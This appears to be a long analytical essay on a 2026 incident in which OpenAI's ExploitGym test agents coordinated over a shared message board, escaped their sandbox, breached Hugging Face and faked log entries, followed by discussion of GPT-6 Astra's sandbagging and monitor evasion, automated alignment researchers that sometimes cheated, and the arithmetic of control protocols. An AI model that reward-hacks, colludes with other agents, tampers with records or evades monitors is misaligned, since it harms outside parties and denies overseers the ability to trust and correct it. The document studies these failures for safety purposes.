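| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored | Told Hugging Face that the agents were probably involved, and blocked ExploitGym |

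Hugging Face disclosed the attack five days after the agents first obtained confidential data from its servers. OpenAI took nine days to connect the attack to its own agents, and by then the attack had been over for a week. OpenAI learned that it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and heard that they had already been revoked, according to a timeline that the programmer Simon Willison put together from OpenAI's talk at a security conference (Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*).

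The discovery also involved some luck. The alarm of 19 July went off only because the agents had separately broken into OpenAI's own infrastructure. But Hugging Face had found the name of one of OpenAI's servers during its own investigation, and would probably have traced the attack eventually.

OpenAI had already gone through the correction loop once. It noticed an exploit on 5 July, closed it and brought a rebuilt server online early on 6 July. The agents reached the internet again by another route less than 48 hours later, whereas sellers of counterfeit handbags typically needed a week or two to reopen after a seizure.

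The capability gap doesn't explain all of this. The agents found flaws in widely used software that its makers didn't know about, which takes skill. But ordinary security tools and staff had noticed suspicious activity at least three times before the attack, and OpenAI had full authority to stop the tests. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says that the company "missed and failed to act on" several signs. The decision of 27 June is the clearest case, because the responders had correctly identified both the test and the message board. They needed to treat this as a reason to stop, which didn't require being better hackers than the agents.

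### How training contributed

The agents were trying to score well on a test that many of them couldn't pass honestly. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and those 198 accounted for 93% of the tasks the agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the board the longer they were allowed to work.

OpenAI reviewed its training records and found that earlier training had rewarded similar behaviour. One agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a positive reward. Agents cheated and probed the surrounding infrastructure increasingly often during the training runs that led to the main model behind the attack.

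OpenAI says it patches the vast majority of the reward hacks it observes. But when a model gets past its grader, the reward changes the model, and patching the task afterwards doesn't undo what it has learned. A spammer who gets past Google's filters, by contrast, only earns money until Google catches him.

### What 1,200 agents wrote to one another and to themselves

Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' behaviour. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks. The outside investigators think most of them were trying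 to learn how the automated scorer worked so they could fool it. Neither account attributes the attack to a wish to harm Hugging Face. One of Hugging Face's investigators told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

The agents cooperated more readily than spammers do. In a ring of link farms, the owner of the largest farm can lose by taking part, so he has a reason to leave. But some of the ExploitGym agents knowingly risked failing their own tasks to run experiments that would help the others. Once the attack had begun, more than 90% of the agents active on the board joined it, although they recognized that it was outside their task and unethical. A developer therefore can't count on agents to leave a group when they gain nothing from it.

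The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited chains of thought, which were very informative. At least 20% of the agents showed interest in tampering with the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some faked entries. But the agents didn't seem interested in disguising their reasoning, even though a scorer with the full transcript could have read that too. OpenAI found them "highly explicit" about their attempts at deception. A monitor with access to the reasoning could therefore have read what the agents were planning, even where the record of their actions was false.

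The two reports differ on how far the tampering got. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs its graders and monitors see. Wijk and colleagues found altered outputs in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Every case they noticed was a small, obvious test, but they couldn't rule out subtler ones.

The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and there was little sign that they were trying to fool people. One of them wrote that its thoughts might not be logged. Agents that expect someone to read their reasoning may be more careful, and future models may learn from published accounts of this incident that developers do read it.

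The investigators also had too much to read themselves. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 100 hours to read a transcript of 2 million tokens, or about 65 working years to read all 1,300 transcripts if each were that long. So the investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol for most of the reading, at a cost of about $400,000 in computing credits.

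GPT-5.6 Sol had itself taken part in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. The rest were copies of an internal research model that OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes as comparable in scale. Wijk and colleagues found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and made mistakes a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided. They saw no specific case of it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed. Although they had the agents' private reasoning, the people running the investigation had to rely on a model they didn't fully trust.

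### Repairs and pauses

OpenAI shut down the research model in stages. By 23 July staff reported that they had stopped all work involving its model family. On 25 July OpenAI ended all training and use of the research model and of models derived from it. On 29 July staff found and stopped one more version. OpenAI later paused any internal work on its next model, GPT-6 Astra, that didn't meet new safety requirements, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

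OpenAI also restricted network access across its research systems, added independent layers of isolation and started building tools to halt tests quickly. The most relevant change for oversight was extending chain-of-thought monitoring, which OpenAI had mostly used on internal coding agents, to the training and evaluation of its leading models. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a concerning sign, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. Staff are expected to pause the work if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that an alert is false.

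OpenAI says that this system would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, because more than 50 agents had joined the message board within hours of the first message. If a monitor had only a 10% chance of flagging each agent, and its misses were independent, it would miss all 50 about once in 200 times (0.9⁵⁰). The misses wouldn't be fully independent, because the agents were mostly copies of one model and might all phrase things in a way the monitor misses. Still, the agents wrote so openly that a monitor would have had many chances to flag them.

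But OpenAI made this claim after it knew what to look for, and detection didn't fail on 27 June. The rule about pausing may therefore matter more than the monitor. In June the test continued because nobody saw a strong enough reason to stop it. Under the new rule, a test stops unless someone can show that the alert is false.

That rule is workable only if false alarms are rare. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests. If a monitor wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless runs, 50,000 harmless runs produce 50 false alarms, which take up 25 hours of staff time at half an hour each. Staff who face many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms too quickly, or ask for a less sensitive monitor.

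OpenAI also points out that its customers' agents have more protection. In preliminary tests, adding the instructions and software OpenAI uses in its products could reduce the models' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym more than 100-fold. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so about testing. Developers have to switch off some safeguards to find out what a model can do, so they run their most capable models with the least protection in tests designed to bring out dangerous skills.

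### A less monitorable successor

On 3 September, seven weeks after the break-in, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) without the monitors noticing. It could also sometimes carry out sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors.

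Sandbagging is a serious gap because OpenAI uses tests of a model's abilities to decide which safeguards it needs, so a model that hides an ability might receive weaker safeguards than it should. The problem also affects full-context monitors, which read the model's actions as well as its reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting "significantly lower full-context monitorability across most output token lengths".

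OpenAI gives two reasons not to read too much into this. First, the evidence comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed Astra to evade monitors, so it shows that Astra can evade them but not that it tends to. The Hugging Face agents illustrate the difference, since they were willing to tamper with records but left their reasoning alone. Second, OpenAI found no sign of Astra hiding reasoning inside unrelated text. If Astra needs to write out its reasoning for a harmful task, a monitor may still be able to read it, so evasion may largely be limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

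The second reason offers less protection than it seems to, because a model could write out the harmless-looking parts of a task, such as how a piece of software works, and leave only the harmful decision unwritten. As models improve, they should also be able to do more tasks with little written reasoning, much as an experienced programmer can do in his head what a beginner has to work out on paper.

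OpenAI also reports that Astra is better aligned than Sol, meaning that it behaves more as its developers intend. In a simulation with more than 54,000 coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for the more serious kinds of misconduct. Like Google's spam counts, this figure depends on how much the monitors miss. Astra would get half as many flags if it misbehaved half as often, or if it misbehaved as often as Sol and the monitors caught half as large a share. The fall in monitorability would have to be very large to explain the whole difference, and OpenAI reports improvements in other tests, so Astra probably does behave better, though the size of the improvement is uncertain. In a note added to the system card on 9 September, OpenAI cautioned that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish reliability, and that readers should take the limits of monitoring into account.

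Astra's architecture has caused a separate dispute. It uses a "looped Transformer", a design that passes information through some of the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more computing before it writes anything. According to Fortune (2026), some experts feared that other companies would copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read a model's reasoning at all. These experts didn't necessarily think that it made Astra itself harder to monitor. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, urged OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

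As Gizmodo points out, Pachocki co-wrote the 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring fragile. OpenAI says it still wants to preserve this kind of monitoring, and it has extended misalignment monitoring to all outside use of Astra with tools, at "significant compute cost". It also says developers need ways to audit a model that don't depend on its chain of thought. The company is therefore using more compute to monitor a signal that is getting weaker, which makes sense as long as the monitoring still catches a good deal of misconduct and nothing better is ready.

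### Automated researchers that repair other models

AI systems can also help with the repairs. Google trained SpamBrain to catch spam that its staff could never have reviewed by hand, and a developer could similarly have models invent and test corrections for other models. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a study from Anthropic and UC Berkeley, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten known failures, including deception, reward hacking and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken opinion).

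For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a training method, and used it to train a small open model for about 30 minutes on one processor. A separate program scored the result on three to five safety benchmarks and rejected methods that made the model significantly less capable. The agents could see one another's methods and scores but not the test questions.

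The score for each benchmark was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. The researchers combined these shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them, so a method that closes none of the gap on one benchmark scores zero overall. As with the suggestion to multiply Google's measures of quality, this means an agent can't make up for failing one test by exploiting another.

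The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on a benchmark the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. For comparison, 28 experienced researchers spent up to eight hours each developing their own methods. The agents beat the best human proposal on all seven failures the researchers had worked on, taking an average of 6.4 hours.

The comparison favored the agents, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, because the human researchers couldn't see their results and try again. The agents' score was also the best of about 150 attempts. If 150 equally good methods had scores that varied by chance with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best would typically score about 5 points too high. Results on the benchmark that the agents never saw are better evidence of whether the methods worked.

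Chen and colleagues also confirmed that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Mostly, the agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score, but in eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the model that reviewed proposals. The researchers caught these attempts partly by reading the agents' chains of thought, so this method too depends on reasoning that monitors can follow. The final check on suspected cheating was another copy of Claude Opus 4.8, which may share the agents' blind spots.

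One experiment came closer to the situation that worries people about superhuman AI. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 5 correct an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. This early version hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After about 60 hours, it scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the released model. That is an impressive result for about 2,400 training examples. But Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 scored 156 and 158 on a general index of capability, so the experiment is weak evidence about much larger gaps.

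More importantly, people had already identified all ten failures and built tests for them. Before May 2026, probably nobody had a benchmark for whether isolated agents would build a message board on a software server. The agents that used the board had also been working for a long time, whereas the automated researchers trained each model for half an hour and could try many ideas quickly. Chen and colleagues expect failures that appear only over days of work to take longer to correct. Their agents weren't strongly trying to evade detection, and the study didn't test whether the improvements last through long further training on other tasks.

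So the automated researchers speed up the part of the correction loop that starts once someone has found a failure and can measure it. That would be valuable even to a developer who had fallen behind in skill. But people, or other models they trust, still have to notice what has gone wrong.

### If the stronger model can't be trusted

Control protocols aim to limit the harm a model can do, even if it is untrustworthy, by having people and trusted models check, restrict or block its actions. The weaker side has an easier task than in debate, because it has to recognize enough dangerous actions and stop them in time, but doesn't have to work out whether the stronger model's answers are true.

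Suppose an attack takes n steps. The monitor flags each step with probability d, and staff act on a flag with probability a. If the steps are independent and one intervention ends the attack, the attack succeeds with probability

(1 − d × a)ⁿ.

With d = 90%, a = 100% and ten steps, the attacker has a one in 10 billion chance of succeeding. If staff act on only one flag in ten, the chance rises to 39%. The monitor is just as good in both cases, but in the second, staff ignore most of its warnings, as happened with the warning of 27 June. If a single step can do the damage, the attack succeeds 10% of the time even when staff act on every flag.

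A weaker side can therefore do quite well against harm that takes many recognizable steps. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents spent days finding credentials, sharing them and working their way further in. The weaker side has much less chance against a single irreversible action, or against steps that each look harmless to it. As the capability gap grows, more of the dangerous steps may look harmless, so d can fall even if the developer does everything else right.

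The weaker side also has to build the restrictions, and the stronger model may be better at finding holes in them. Several layers help if they fail independently. Three layers that each fail 5% of the time would all fail together once in 8,000 tries. But in the OpenAI tests, one shared server gave the agents a place to exchange messages and a way onto the internet, so breaking into it defeated two restrictions. OpenAI now says each safeguard should have independent backups.

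Finally, the trusted model has to remain trustworthy while it reads what the other model writes. Wijk and colleagues worried that reading the transcripts might make GPT-5.6 Sol more inclined to collude with the agents it was investigating. A developer can lower that risk by using an older model that has shown no such tendency, but older models are usually less capable and will probably miss more. The developer can also compensate for a weak monitor by blocking every action the monitor doesn't understand, but the system then gets much less done, as in Overman and Bayati's experiment with sabotaged software.
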